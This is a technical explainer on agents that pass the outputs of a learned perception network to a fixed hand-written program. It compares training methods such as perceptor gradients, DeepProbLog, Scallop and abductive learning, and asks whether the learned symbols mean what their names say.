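# Agents that feed learned perception into a hand-written program, and whether their intermediate symbols can be interpreted

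## Splitting an agent into perception and program

In some artificial agents, a neural network turns raw input, such as an image, into a few named values, and a hand-written program turns those values into an action. *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a small example, in which an agent stands on a five-by-five grid drawn in the style of Minecraft. The network turns an image of the grid into three whole numbers that a person can read as "column 3, row 2, facing north". A route planner uses these numbers and a goal to work out a path, then returns the path's first step, which is either a move to one of the four neighbouring squares or a turn on the spot by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The process repeats with each new image.

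The planner is an off-the-shelf copy of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Its only inputs are the goal and the three numbers, so it never receives the image. Anyone who wants to know why the agent turned left can therefore look up the numbers and follow the program from there. But if the first number represents something other than the column, the explanation will rest on a false assumption, even if the reader follows the program correctly.

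### Terms and notation

An *observation*, s, is what the agent receives from its surroundings at one moment, here a single image. An *action*, a, is one of the things the agent can do. A *reward* is a number that the task's designer assigns to the result of an action. In the grid task, the agent receives +1 when it gets closer to the goal, +5 when it reaches the right square and +5 when it turns to the right heading. It loses 0.5 at every step, which favours short routes. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from an observation. Most policies are partly random, so π(a|s) stands for the probability of action a given observation s. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that maximizes total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

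A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, collectively written θ. Training changes the parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the score. Nobody chooses their individual values, and a person can learn very little about what the function does by reading them.

In a conventional agent of this kind one network computes the whole policy, from pixels to action. Penkov and Ramamoorthy cut the policy in two:

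- The *perception network* ψ(σ|s), their "perceptor", gives the probability of each possible setting of the symbols σ for an observation s. A *symbol* is a named variable that passes from the network to the program. In the grid task σ = (x, y, α), where x and y run from 1 to 5 and the heading α runs from 1 to 4.
- The *task program* ρ takes the symbols and returns an action: a = ρ(σ). The goal stays the same for a whole episode, so it counts as part of ρ.

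At each step the network computes its probabilities, the agent draws one value for each symbol, and the program does the rest. With a program that always gives the same output for the same input, all the chance in the agent's behaviour comes from the network. The probability of an action is then the total probability of the symbol settings that lead to it:

π(a|s) = Σ ψ(σ|s), where the sum runs over every σ for which ρ(σ) = a.

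The grid agent has 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 possible settings of σ but only seven actions. For any one goal, many settings must lead to the same action, so a correct move alone does not show which setting the network produced.

A task program can be far simpler than a route planner. For the textbook problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Penkov and Ramamoorthy used a single rule from control theory. The rule computes a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the rate at which each is changing, then pushes the cart left or right depending on the sign of the sum.

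### Reasons for the split

The case for building agents this way began with criticisms of agents that consist of one large network. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledged that such agents had achieved impressive results on Atari games and Go. But the agents needed very large amounts of training data, and one that did well at a task often did badly at a very similar one. They reacted without planning or reasoning about causes, and it was hard to extract a chain of reasoning from them that a person could follow.

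A hand-written program might reduce the data needed for training, because it supplies knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn from rewards. The planner already contains the layout of the grid and a method for finding routes, so the network only has to locate the agent. Penkov and Ramamoorthy point out that a person can often sketch a solution in abstract terms much more easily than label many images. They hypothesized that such a sketch makes the symbols quicker to learn.

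The split also makes the perception network reusable, since a network that outputs a position can serve any program that needs one. In a single large network, the same information, if it is present at all, may be spread over many layers, with no obvious place to extract it.

The third attraction is that people might be able to read the agent's decisions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of systems that join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, describes the promise as reliability, with every decision traceable to well-defined concepts. Readable symbols would also allow formal verification, in which engineers prove that a system obeys a rule instead of testing it on examples. For instance, they might want to prove that a self-driving car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The proof applies to the real road only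 if the symbol `pedestrian` turns on when there is a pedestrian.

Reuse and readability depend on what the symbols mean in a way that the saving in data does not. A network could quickly learn to feed the planner numbers that produce good moves, even if some of those numbers were wrong.

### From learned rules to a fixed program

Garnelo and colleagues proposed an agent with a neural "back end", which turns pixels into symbols, and a symbolic "front end", which chooses the actions. They tested a prototype on a simple game in which a plus sign moves around a board, gaining a point for each cross it touches and losing one for each circle. The back end was a small network that had learned to compress and reconstruct 5,000 unlabeled images of the game's pieces. Places where the network responded strongly counted as objects, and objects that produced similar responses received the same type number.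 Hand-designed steps then tracked the objects from frame to frame. For each pair of types, the front end learned a table of how much reward to expect from each move at each relative position, and the agent took the move with the highest total expected reward.

When the objects were arranged in a regular grid, a standard all-neural agent called DQN soon learned to touch only crosses, while only about 70% of the objects the symbolic agent touched were crosses. When the objects were placed at random, the symbolic agent still reached about 70%, but DQN remained near chance (50%) after 1,000 rounds of training. The same gap appeared when both agents trained on the grid and were then tested on random layouts. Garnelo and colleagues could also trace a single move back to the table entries behind it, but the game was too simple for this to be a strong test of readability.

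Soon afterwards, *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) described a system that learns source code and perception networks together. In one group of tasks, it received a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits and the sum of one row or column. From these it had to learn a short program of moves, reads and additions, as well as a network that recognises digits, without labels for individual digits. The system kept its networks in a shared library that later tasks could use. After a sequence of eight tasks, it scored 86–87% on the four addition tasks, while the best purely neural system on each scored between 35% and 60%. Its accuracy on the first task kept rising after the examples for that task had stopped, because later tasks were still improving the digit network. This is good early evidence for reuse, though on very small problems. Learning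 the code was the harder part, and in a later task that required a loop, only 2 of 100 random starts produced a correct program.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy no longer have the agent learn the program. A person writes it and it stays fixed, while their training method, perceptor gradients, trains only the perception network. The method needs rewards but no labels for the symbols.

A fixed program determines the role of every symbol before training begins. For example, the planner will use whatever the network puts in the first slot as a column. When the program is learned, as in the two earlier systems, a symbol's role and the observations that trigger it are learned together, and each can adapt to oddities in the other. Gaunt and colleagues explain that if a program under training can choose freely among several untrained networks, the whole set acts as one big network that nobody can usefully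 take apart afterwards. They therefore allowed at most one new network per task. With a learned program, a person also has to work out what the code does, as well as what the symbols stand for.

### Names and meanings

Penkov and Ramamoorthy write that the program "attaches a semantic meaning to the learnt representations". Whether a program can do that is an old question. *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 1990 paper by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, asked how the symbols inside a machine could have any meaning beyond what their readers give them. Harnad defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, not on what they stand for. People can interpret the system, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

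The *symbol grounding problem* is the problem of how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Harnad illustrates it with a person who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already has a language might just manage it, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, and a machine that has only symbols is in that position.

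Harnad argued that picking out the things a symbol refers to is nearly the whole problem of cognition, so the standard reply, that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, takes the hard part for granted. He proposed a hybrid. Learned detectors would find the features that separate, say, horses from mules and donkeys, the names of such categories would serve as the elementary symbols, and longer descriptions would combine those names. Neural networks were the natural candidate for the detectors. An agent with a perception network and a task program looks much like this, except that Harnad did not want a free-standing symbolic module. A* is such a module, because the same code would plan routes just as readily from random numbers.

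In the two-part agent, a symbol's *grounding* is its link to the observations that switch it on, and its *intended meaning* is the feature of the world that the program's author had in mind when naming it. Garnelo and colleagues considered deep learning a workable answer to the grounding problem when people supply labelled examples. The grid agent's network had no such labels and learned from images and rewards, so its symbols acquired whatever grounding led the planner to actions that earned reward.

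McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, had already raised a version of this worry about code, complaining that AI researchers name pieces of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then mislead other people, and above all themselves, about what the code does. McDermott called such names *wishful mnemonics*. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott proposes calling the main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it "implements some part of understanding". Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of modern benchmarks, such as those for "reading comprehension", on which a system can score well through statistical shortcuts.

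The remedy works as a test on the grid agent. If someone renames x, y and α as G0034, G0035 and G0036 throughout the program, the planner returns the same paths, the agent earns the same rewards, and training changes the network's parameters in the same way. The names have no effect on what the agent does or learns, so they cannot be evidence of what the network stores in those variables.

The way the program uses the variable does have an effect. If the network mixed up columns and rows, the planner would send the agent the wrong way and the rewards would drop. The program's structure therefore rules out some wrong groundings, and how many depends on the program. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car whose program stops it if `pedestrian` or `red_light` is on. A network that swaps the two symbols still drives correctly under that rule, so the swap is a *reasoning shortcut*,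 a wrong grounding that gives correct outputs on every training case. They suggest that people overlook this possibility because names and meanings agree by construction in ordinary logic programming, and people naturally expect the same when a network fills in the values.

### Three questions about the symbols

People who call a two-part agent interpretable may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

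To check whether a symbol tracks what its name says, one has to compare it with the true state of the world over many observations. This is easy in a simulated grid, because the simulator holds the agent's real position. For a car, people have to label the images, which must include scenes with a pedestrian and no red light, or the comparison will miss a network that confuses the two.

A symbol can match its name and still carry extra information that the program may act on. The grid agent passes on three whole numbers, which can form only 100 different messages, so each step carries less than seven bits of information. If a network passes on a probability instead, `red_light` might be 0.93 in some scenes and 0.97 in others. The difference may encode an unrelated fact about the image, and later stages of the agent may respond to it. Researchers call this *leakage*. An observer who reads "red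 light: yes" then has only part of the reason for the decision.

Only experiments can show whether people do better with the symbols than without them. Such experiments would test whether someone who has the symbols can predict the agent's next move, find a fault or repair the program better than someone who has only the images and the actions. Correct symbols might still not help, for instance because there are too many to follow, and incorrect ones could do harm. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that stops for pedestrians but, when asked why, reports a red light.

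## Training perception through a fixed program

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. A *loss* measures how bad the network's output is, and its *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, which shows the direction in which to adjust that parameter. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the calculation and multiplying the derivatives of its steps. If one step has a derivative of zero, the gradient is zero for every earlier parameter that affects the loss only through that step.

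A hand-written program usually doesn't provide useful derivatives for training the network. The planner in the grid task accepts only whole numbers and returns one of seven actions, so it can't process a column of 3.01. The pole-balancing rule accepts fractions, but a slight change in the angle almost never changes the sign of the weighted sum, so the push stays the same and the derivative is zero. Any if-statement creates the same problem. If the images were labelled with the correct symbols, the network could learn from those labels without the program's derivatives, but no such labels are available here.

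### Perceptor gradients

Penkov and Ramamoorthy get around the obstacle with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It differentiates only the network's probabilities, which do change smoothly with the parameters. Everything that happens after the agent draws a symbol counts as an experiment with a numerical result. Training repeats these steps:

1. The network turns the current image into probabilities for the symbol settings, and the agent draws one setting, σ.
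2. The program turns σ into an action. The agent takes the action and receives a reward and a new image.
3. When the episode ends, the training code works out the *return* R for each step, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later ones discounted.
4. The code compares each return with a *baseline* b(s), a prediction of the return made from image s alone. If the return beat the baseline, the code changes θ to make the same σ more likely for that image. If the return fell short, it makes σ less likely.

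With J for the expected return and n for the number of episodes, the update follows the estimate

∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇log ψ(σ|s) · (R − b(s)),

where the sum runs over every step of every episode.

The standard formula for REINFORCE contains log π(a|s), the log-probability of the action, where this one contains log ψ(σ|s). Penkov and Ramamoorthy's main theorem justifies this substitution. In the proof, the probability of an episode, including its symbols, is the product of the chance of the first image and, for each step, the chance ψ(σ|s) of the symbols, the chance p(a|σ) of the action given the symbols, and the chance of the next image. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the log ψ terms contain θ, so the other terms drop out of the gradient. The program's term p(a|σ) is 1 for the action that the program returns and 0 for every other action, whatever θ is. The program can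 therefore contain loops, conditions or a priority queue, as A* does, provided that it returns an action in finite time.

The theorem gives the policy as π(a|s) = p(a|σ) ψ(σ|s). Strictly, the right-hand side is the joint probability of drawing σ and taking action a. The probability of the action alone is the sum of these terms over all σ. The proof still holds because the recorded episode includes the symbols, but the difference affects what the network can learn from rewards.

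Subtracting the baseline changes how much the updates scatter around their average, but not the average itself. The probabilities of all settings add up to 1, so the average of ∇log ψ(σ|s) over the network's own draws is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline that does not depend on σ. Penkov and Ramamoorthy train a second network to predict the baseline.

Most software minimizes a loss, so the quantity to maximize needs a minus sign:

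L = −Σ log ψ(σ|s) · (R − b(s)) + Σ (R − b(s))².

The first term trains the perception network, treating R − b(s) as a fixed number, and the second trains the baseline. The paper omits the first term's minus sign. Gradient descent on the printed formula would therefore make symbols less likely when they came before a good return. This is presumably an error in the text, since the agents in the paper did learn.

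For the grid tasks, Penkov and Ramamoorthy also trained a *decoder*, a network that redraws the image from the symbols, and added its reconstruction error to the loss. Sampling σ would block the gradient from the decoder, so for this part they used Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to picking one option at random from a list.

### One update in numbers

In a simple example, an agent in a corridor uses a single symbol, which is L if the agent is at the left end and N otherwise. The network computes a score z, called a *logit*, which determines the probability of L as P(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the current image, P(L) = 0.6. If the symbol is L, the program moves the agent right, which earns a reward of 1. If it is N, the agent stays put and earns 0. The baseline is the average reward, 0.6.

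The derivative of log P(L) with respect to z is 1 − P(L) = 0.4, and the derivative of log P(N) is −P(L) = −0.6. The update to z is then:

- 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 if the agent draws L
- −0.6 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.36 if the agent draws N

Both updates make L more likely, because a success after L and a failure after N are both evidence for L. Their average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The expected reward in this example is P(L), whose slope is P(L) × (1 − P(L)), also 0.24, so the random updates match the slope on average. Without the baseline, the updates would be 0.4 after L and 0 after N. Their average would still be 0.24, but their standard deviation would double from about 0.10 to 0.20.

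This calculation does not include the agent's position. If moving right also earned a reward of 1 in the middle of the corridor, the same update would train the network to output L there.

### The price of sampling

In a longer episode, the return also depends on every later draw, so a bad return can follow a good symbol. This noise gets worse as the number of symbols grows. In *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) gave a network pictures of handwritten formulas such as 3 + 5 × 2, along with the value of each formula but no labels for the symbols. A formula of seven symbols has four digits and three operators, so there are 640,000 combinations, very few of which give the right value. With a reward of 1 for the right value, 0 for anything else and no baseline, every wrong guess produces an update of zero. REINFORCE got 3.4% of the values and 17.0% of the symbols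 right. When the researchers first trained the network on a small labelled set, REINFORCE got 68.5% of the values right.

REINFORCE looks better on the same kind of task in a later comparison, *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024). With 100 draws for each training formula and no initial training on labelled symbols, it got 88.3% of the values right, but it got only 13.8% right on the sum of four handwritten digits. One possible reason for the gap is that a tenth of the training formulas are single digits. The value of such a formula is the digit itself, so it acts as a symbol label, and the sums include no such examples. The choice of network also matters, since Solko-Breslin and colleagues had reported lower scores for REINFORCE before they switched it to a different digit network.

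*Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2023) introduces IndeCateR, a method that reduces the noise by sampling less. It applies when the network predicts each symbol independently. It takes one symbol at a time, tries every value of that symbol and draws only the others at random. To handle the column in the grid task, it would draw a row and a heading, then run the program for all five columns. De Smet and colleagues prove that the estimate is still right on average and that its variance is never higher than REINFORCE's. IndeCateR needs more runs of the program, up to the number of symbols times the number of values times the number of samples. One pass over the grid agent's symbols would take 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 runs.

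Running a planner 14 times takes little compute, but an agent also needs the return each of the 14 actions would have brought, and in the real world it can take only one of them. It would need a simulator that can go back to an earlier state, or a learned estimate of the missing returns. Perceptor gradients need neither, because they use only the returns from actions the agent took.

### Averaging over every symbol value

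Another approach is to add up all the possibilities instead of sampling them. DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, describe, attaches a network's probabilities to the facts in a logic program. The probability of an output y is then the total probability of the symbol settings that lead to it:

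P(y|s) = Σ ψ(σ|s), where the sum runs over every σ for which the program returns y.

In one example, the network receives a picture of a 0 and a picture of a 1, and the training data give only their sum, 1. For the first picture, the network assigns probability 0.8 to the digit 0 and 0.1 to the digit 1. For the second, it assigns 0.2 to 0 and 0.6 to 1. The sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. This expression is smooth, and if the second picture's probability of being a 1 rises by 0.01, the probability of the right sum rises by 0.008. Training uses the chain rule to carry such derivatives back into the network and raise log P(y|s) over all the examples.

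A *relaxation* is a smooth stand-in for a logical program. In DeepProbLog, the rules stay exact and only the probability of the output is smooth. Logic Tensor Networks instead replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This avoids the sum over settings, but Marconato and colleagues point out that two logically equivalent rules can then become different functions.

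DeepProbLog's sum and REINFORCE optimize nearly the same objective. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is exactly P(y|s). REINFORCE maximizes P(y|s) and DeepProbLog maximizes its logarithm, so for a single example their average updates point in the same direction, but REINFORCE's is P(y|s) times as large. When an untrained network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the right answer, REINFORCE's average update is a thousand times smaller than DeepProbLog's. About one sample in a thousand produces a large update and the rest produce none, while DeepProbLog gets a usable gradient from the first example.

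The sum can require a lot of computation, because the number of settings can grow exponentially with the number of symbols. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling each query into a circuit that reuses shared parts of the calculation, but *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) reports that it still took 40 days to process 4,000 training examples of four-digit sums. The program must also be written in a logic language that the system can analyze, which rules out an ordinary planner or a call to an outside service. Finally, the method needs a target output. For an agent, that means either the correct action, which rewards do not specify, or some way of turning rewards into targets.

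### Scallop and PacMan-Maze

Scallop, the language that Li, Huang and Naik built, reduces computation by keeping only the k most probable derivations of each output. On four-digit sums, one pass through the training data took 77 seconds with k = 3 and 4,329 seconds with k = 10. They train on known answers in most of their tasks, but one, PacMan-Maze, uses rewards.

The agent sees a 200-by-200-pixel image of a five-by-five board with the player, a goal flag and up to five enemies in random places. It can move up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 1 only for reaching the flag, and the game ends if it hits an enemy. A network takes the pixels of one cell at a time and outputs the probabilities that the cell contains the player, the goal or an enemy. A logic program of about 30 lines treats cells without enemies as safe, joins neighbouring safe cells into paths, and scores each move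 by whether it begins a safe path to the goal. Every cell also carries a factor of 0.99, so longer paths score lower. Scallop turns rewards into training targets with Q-learning, which trains an estimate of each action's future reward to match the rewards the agent receives.

After 50 episodes of training, the Scallop agent reached the goal in 99.4% of test games. The neural baseline, a deep Q-network that predicts the value of each move from the whole image, reached the goal in 84.9% of test games after 50,000 episodes. Li, Huang and Naik limited episodes to 30 moves, so the Scallop agent learned from at most 1,500 moves.

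It also started with a great deal of knowledge. Its author had already specified:

- the size of the board and how the image divides into cells
- the kinds of thing that a cell can contain
- the effect of each of the four moves
- that enemies block a path and that the aim is to reach the goal
- that a board has at most one player, one goal and five enemies, with a penalty during training for predictions that break these limits

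Li, Huang and Naik acknowledge that the program encodes rules of the game that the baseline lacks and could not easily take in. The thousandfold saving therefore comes from comparing an agent that has to discover how the game works with one that has to learn what four kinds of cell look like. This is strong evidence that a correct program can replace a lot of experience, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from the planning rules and how much from receiving the image already cut into cells. The success rate also measures games won, so it does not directly show how accurately the agent identifies cells.

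### Working backwards from the answer

*Abduction* means reasoning from a result to something that would explain it. In abductive learning, the training code finds symbols that would have led the program to the right output, then treats them as if a person had supplied them as labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes a reasoning module that lists every symbol setting compatible with the known answer, then selects the one closest to the network's current prediction. The network trains on this setting, called a *pseudo-label*, without any gradient passing through the program, and the cycle repeats.

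Li and colleagues search back through the formula instead of listing every setting. Suppose the network reads 3 + 5 and the right value is 7. Changing one symbol can repair the formula in two ways, as 2 + 5 or as 3 + 4. If the network gave the first picture a probability of 0.5 for 3 and 0.4 for 2, the first repair scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If it gave the second picture 0.9 for 5 and 0.05 for 4, the second repair scores about 0.06. The search picks 2 + 5, and the network trains on that. A longer version of the search makes several changes in a row, some of them random.

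This search reached 98.5% on the handwritten formulas where REINFORCE reached 3.4%, and it still reached 93.3% with a quarter of the training data. It turns wrong guesses into training examples, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline learns nothing from them. But Li and colleagues found that the search can make *spurious corrections*, which produce the right value from the wrong symbols, and they left open how to avoid them.

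A softer form of abduction keeps every compatible setting and weights each by the network's current probability for it. Li and colleagues show that the resulting update is exactly the gradient of log P(y|s), which DeepProbLog maximizes. Keeping only the best explanation takes less computation, but Marconato and colleagues note that abductive learning is more prone to getting stuck in poor solutions than methods that sum over all settings.

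Because the network's own guesses decide which explanation becomes the label, early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, analyse the soft form in a simplified model with fixed image features and symbols that are either true or false. They assume that any two compatible explanations differ in at least two symbols. They prove that once the network gives more than half its probability to symbol settings that satisfy all the rules, no later change to the optimizer, within certain limits on step size, will reverse any symbol in its current explanation, even if that explanation is wrong. In experiments with full networks on image tasks, two standard optimizers, SGD and Adam, settled on different explanations of the same data. Gao and Jiang also prove that training can get stuck on wrong symbols even when only the correct explanation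 satisfies every rule.

Abduction can use a program that isn't smooth, as long as the program can run backwards or is small enough to search. Like relaxation, it works only when the right output is known. In the grid task, even if an expert named the right move, about 14 symbol settings on average could explain it.

### How the methods compare

Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose ISED, which combines sampling with summation. It samples some symbol settings, runs the program on each and records the outputs. It then computes the probability of the right output as DeepProbLog would, but using only the sampled settings. The program can be anything that runs, including Python code or a query to GPT-4. The researchers tested ISED against four of the methods above, without symbol labels, giving the sampling methods 100 runs of the program per training example. The table shows the percentage of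 correct outputs.

| Method | Sum of 2 digits | Sum of 3 digits | Sum of 4 digits | Formulas | Leaf species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 95.1 | 93.8 | timed out | timed out | 39.7 |
| Scallop | 91.2 | 91.9 | 80.1 | 96.7 | 81.1 |
| REINFORCE | 74.5 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 88.3 | 40.2 |
| IndeCateR | 96.5 | 93.8 | 92.6 | 95.1 | 78.7 |
| ISED | 80.3 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 82.3 |

In the leaf task, the network predicts a leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a decision tree uses them to identify the species. When GPT-4 replaced the tree, DeepProbLog and Scallop could not run the task, while ISED reached 80.0% accuracy and REINFORCE 53.8%.

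REINFORCE's score drops the most as symbols are added, and more samples do not help. On sums of eight digits, it scored 8.3% with both 80 and 800 samples per example, while IndeCateR rose from 5.4% to 89.6%. ISED reached 87.3% with only 80 samples, but on sums of 16 digits it scored at most 8.1%, even with 1,600. A variant of IndeCateR with better sampling reached 83.5% on the 16-digit sums.

These are one-step problems with known answers, so the ranking may not carry over to agents. An agent that learns from rewards isn't told the correct action, and its mistakes change what it sees next. REINFORCE learns the least from each example, but it also requires the least from the program and the environment, since it needs only one program run, one action and one reward. The grid agent is a relatively easy case for REINFORCE because it has only three symbols and receives a reward at every step.

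Penkov and Ramamoorthy could have removed part of the noise by running A* on all 100 settings for a given goal. This gives the exact probability of every action, so training would not need to rely on the one setting the agent happened to draw. With five more symbols of five values each, the same calculation would take more than 300,000 runs.

### Training perception on its own

The simplest method avoids the problem by training the network before connecting it to the program. This requires symbol labels or a network already trained on them. The program can then be of any kind, training uses ordinary gradients, and the labels directly specify what each symbol should mean.

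Researchers often combine training through a fixed program with one of the other methods. For a task in which GPT-4 names a type of room from a list of the objects in it, Solko-Breslin and colleagues froze an existing object detector and trained only a small network on top. For Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits, they started from networks that could already read digits. NASR, a method designed for fine-tuning such networks, did best on Sudoku, with 82.8%. On the digit sums, where it had no trained network to start from, it scored about 5 or 6%. A good score for an end-to-end method may therefore depend heavily on labels from an earlier stage, and those labels may also be why the symbols make sense.

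### Return depends only on the actions

A program without memory chooses each action from the current symbols alone. Nothing outside the agent responds to the symbols, only to the action. Adding up over the symbols therefore gives the probability of an episode as

P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

The rewards depend on the observations and the actions, so the policy π determines the expected return J. The perception network affects J only through π(a|s), the sum of ψ(σ|s) over every σ that leads to action a. Any two perception networks that give the same sums have the same expected return, whatever the rewards are, so reward cannot distinguish symbols that lead to the same action. Relaxation and abduction have the same limit because they also distinguish symbols only by the program's output.

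When the goal changes between episodes, as it does in the grid task, each goal gives a different ρ, so reward fails to separate two settings only if they lead to the same action for every goal. The result does not cover programs that store symbols for later use, because two settings can lead to the same action now and different actions later. A decoder adds a loss term that does depend directly on σ. This term favours symbols from which the decoder can redraw the image, regardless of how the symbols are named.

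Training may still lead the network to strongly favor one of several settings that earn the same reward. Suppose that, for one image, settings A and B both lead to an action that earns 1, while C leads to one that earns 0, and that the network gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The expected reward is 0.4, and moving probability from A to B does not change it. If each setting has its own logit, the average REINFORCE update to that logit is the setting's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. This gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A, 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for C. A's logit increases more than B's only because A started with a higher probability. If B had started at 0.3 and A at 0.1, B's logit would have increased more, whichever of them described the scene correctly.

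## What the symbols meant in the cart-pole and Minecraft experiments

Penkov and Ramamoorthy tested perceptor gradients on three simulated tasks in 2019. On two of them, they compared the trained network's symbols with the true state of the world. The table shows how fast the agents learned, measured by average reward per episode. The baseline in each task is an ordinary neural policy that has a single learned layer in place of the program.

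| Task | Program | Agent with the program | Neural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | linear control rule | near the maximum of 199 after about 3,000 iterations | near the maximum after about 7,000 |
| Go to pose | A* | near the optimum of about 11.35 after 2,000 | approached 10 after more than 30,000 |
| Collect wood | A* | optimal in under 3,000, starting from a network trained on the previous task | much lower |

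### The cart-pole program reads one weighted sum

In the cart-pole task, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the simulator's current version, every push has the same force and every step earns a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or time runs out.

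The perception network receives the last four frames because a single frame cannot show movement. Each frame is a greyscale image of 32 by 128 pixels. The symbols are the cart's position x, its velocity v, the pole's angle φ and its angular velocity ω. For each symbol, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the agent draws a value from it.

The program is a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard controller in engineering. Its designer decides how heavily to penalize departures from the balanced state and how heavily to penalize force. A routine calculation then finds the fixed weights, or gains, that minimize the total penalty, which here is

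J = ∫ [1000(x² + v² + φ² + ω²) + u²] dt,

where u is the force. Penalties in this ratio should make the first gain about −31.6, but Penkov and Ramamoorthy give the gains as K = [−1, −2.25, −30.74, −7.07], so they may have used a different ratio. The argument below takes the printed gains as they stand.

The controller's formula is u = −Kσ. The simulator accepts pushes of only one size, so the program uses only the sign of u. It pushes right if

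x + 2.25v + 30.74φ + 7.07ω > 0

and left otherwise.

If the cart is motionless at the centre and the pole leans by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the four values are (0, 0, 0.1, 0) and the sum is 3.074. The values (3.074, 0, 0, 0), which describe an upright pole on a cart far to the right, give the same sum, so the program pushes right in both cases. A real cart cannot be at 3.074, because the episode ends at 2.4, but the network can still output that number. Two states within the limits can also have the same sum, such as an upright pole on a cart at 1.5 and a pole leaning 2.8 degrees on a centred cart. Because the program uses only the sign of the sum, states with different sums can also lead to the same push.

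The random draws do not help separate the symbols. A weighted sum of independent normal draws is also normal, so the chance of a push to the right depends only on the sum's mean divided by its standard deviation. The network produces eight numbers for each image, four means and four variances, and they affect the action only through this ratio. A network could therefore output the whole weighted sum in the position slot and zeros in the other three and, with the right amount of noise, balance the pole exactly as well as a network that output all four quantities correctly.

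So training on reward could not have forced the network to output the four quantities separately. It may still have done so, but the only way to find out is to examine its outputs.

### Position and angle without velocity

Penkov and Ramamoorthy first used one episode with known true states to find the rotation and scaling that best aligned the four outputs with those states. After this alignment, the outputs for position and angle closely followed the true values over a whole episode, but those for the two velocities did not and had large variances.

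Rotating a list of four numbers mixes them together, so the "angle" in the published plot may combine several of the numbers that the program received. The paper does not report which rotation the fit produced. The experiment shows that someone with labels for one episode can recover position and angle from the outputs, but not whether the angle can be read from the third slot without labels, as the symbol's name suggests.

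The LQR's penalty is a poor guide to which wrong groundings the agent could have learned. The published reason for allowing a rotation is that it does not affect this penalty. Penkov and Ramamoorthy show that rotating the list leaves the sum of the four squares unchanged, and that scaling the list only scales the penalty. But the program's gains are fixed before training starts, and most rotations change the actions those gains produce. For instance, reversing the sign of all four numbers is a rotation in four dimensions, so it leaves the penalty unchanged, but it makes the program push the wrong way every time. Writing the whole weighted sum in the first slot is not a rotation, yet it preserves every action.

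Position and angle came out as separate quantities, which is a little surprising. For any image, the derivatives of the expected return with respect to the four means are in the ratio 1 : 2.25 : 30.74 : 7.07, because the means matter only through the weighted sum. Reward therefore pushes all four up or down together and does not separate position from angle. The separation may have come from the baseline network that predicts returns, though the paper does not test this. That network shares its image-processing layers with the perception network, and to predict how long the pole will stay up, those layers need to represent both the pole's lean and the cart's distance to the edge.

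Penkov and Ramamoorthy explain the missing velocities by reporting that the controller can balance the pole without them. This is hard to reconcile with *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2019), in which a neural agent without memory failed at cart-pole when the researchers hid the velocities. That version of the task allows pushes of varying strength, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But there is a physical reason to expect trouble if the controller ignores speed, since nothing then slows the pole as it swings back through the upright position, and each slightly late push makes the next swing larger.

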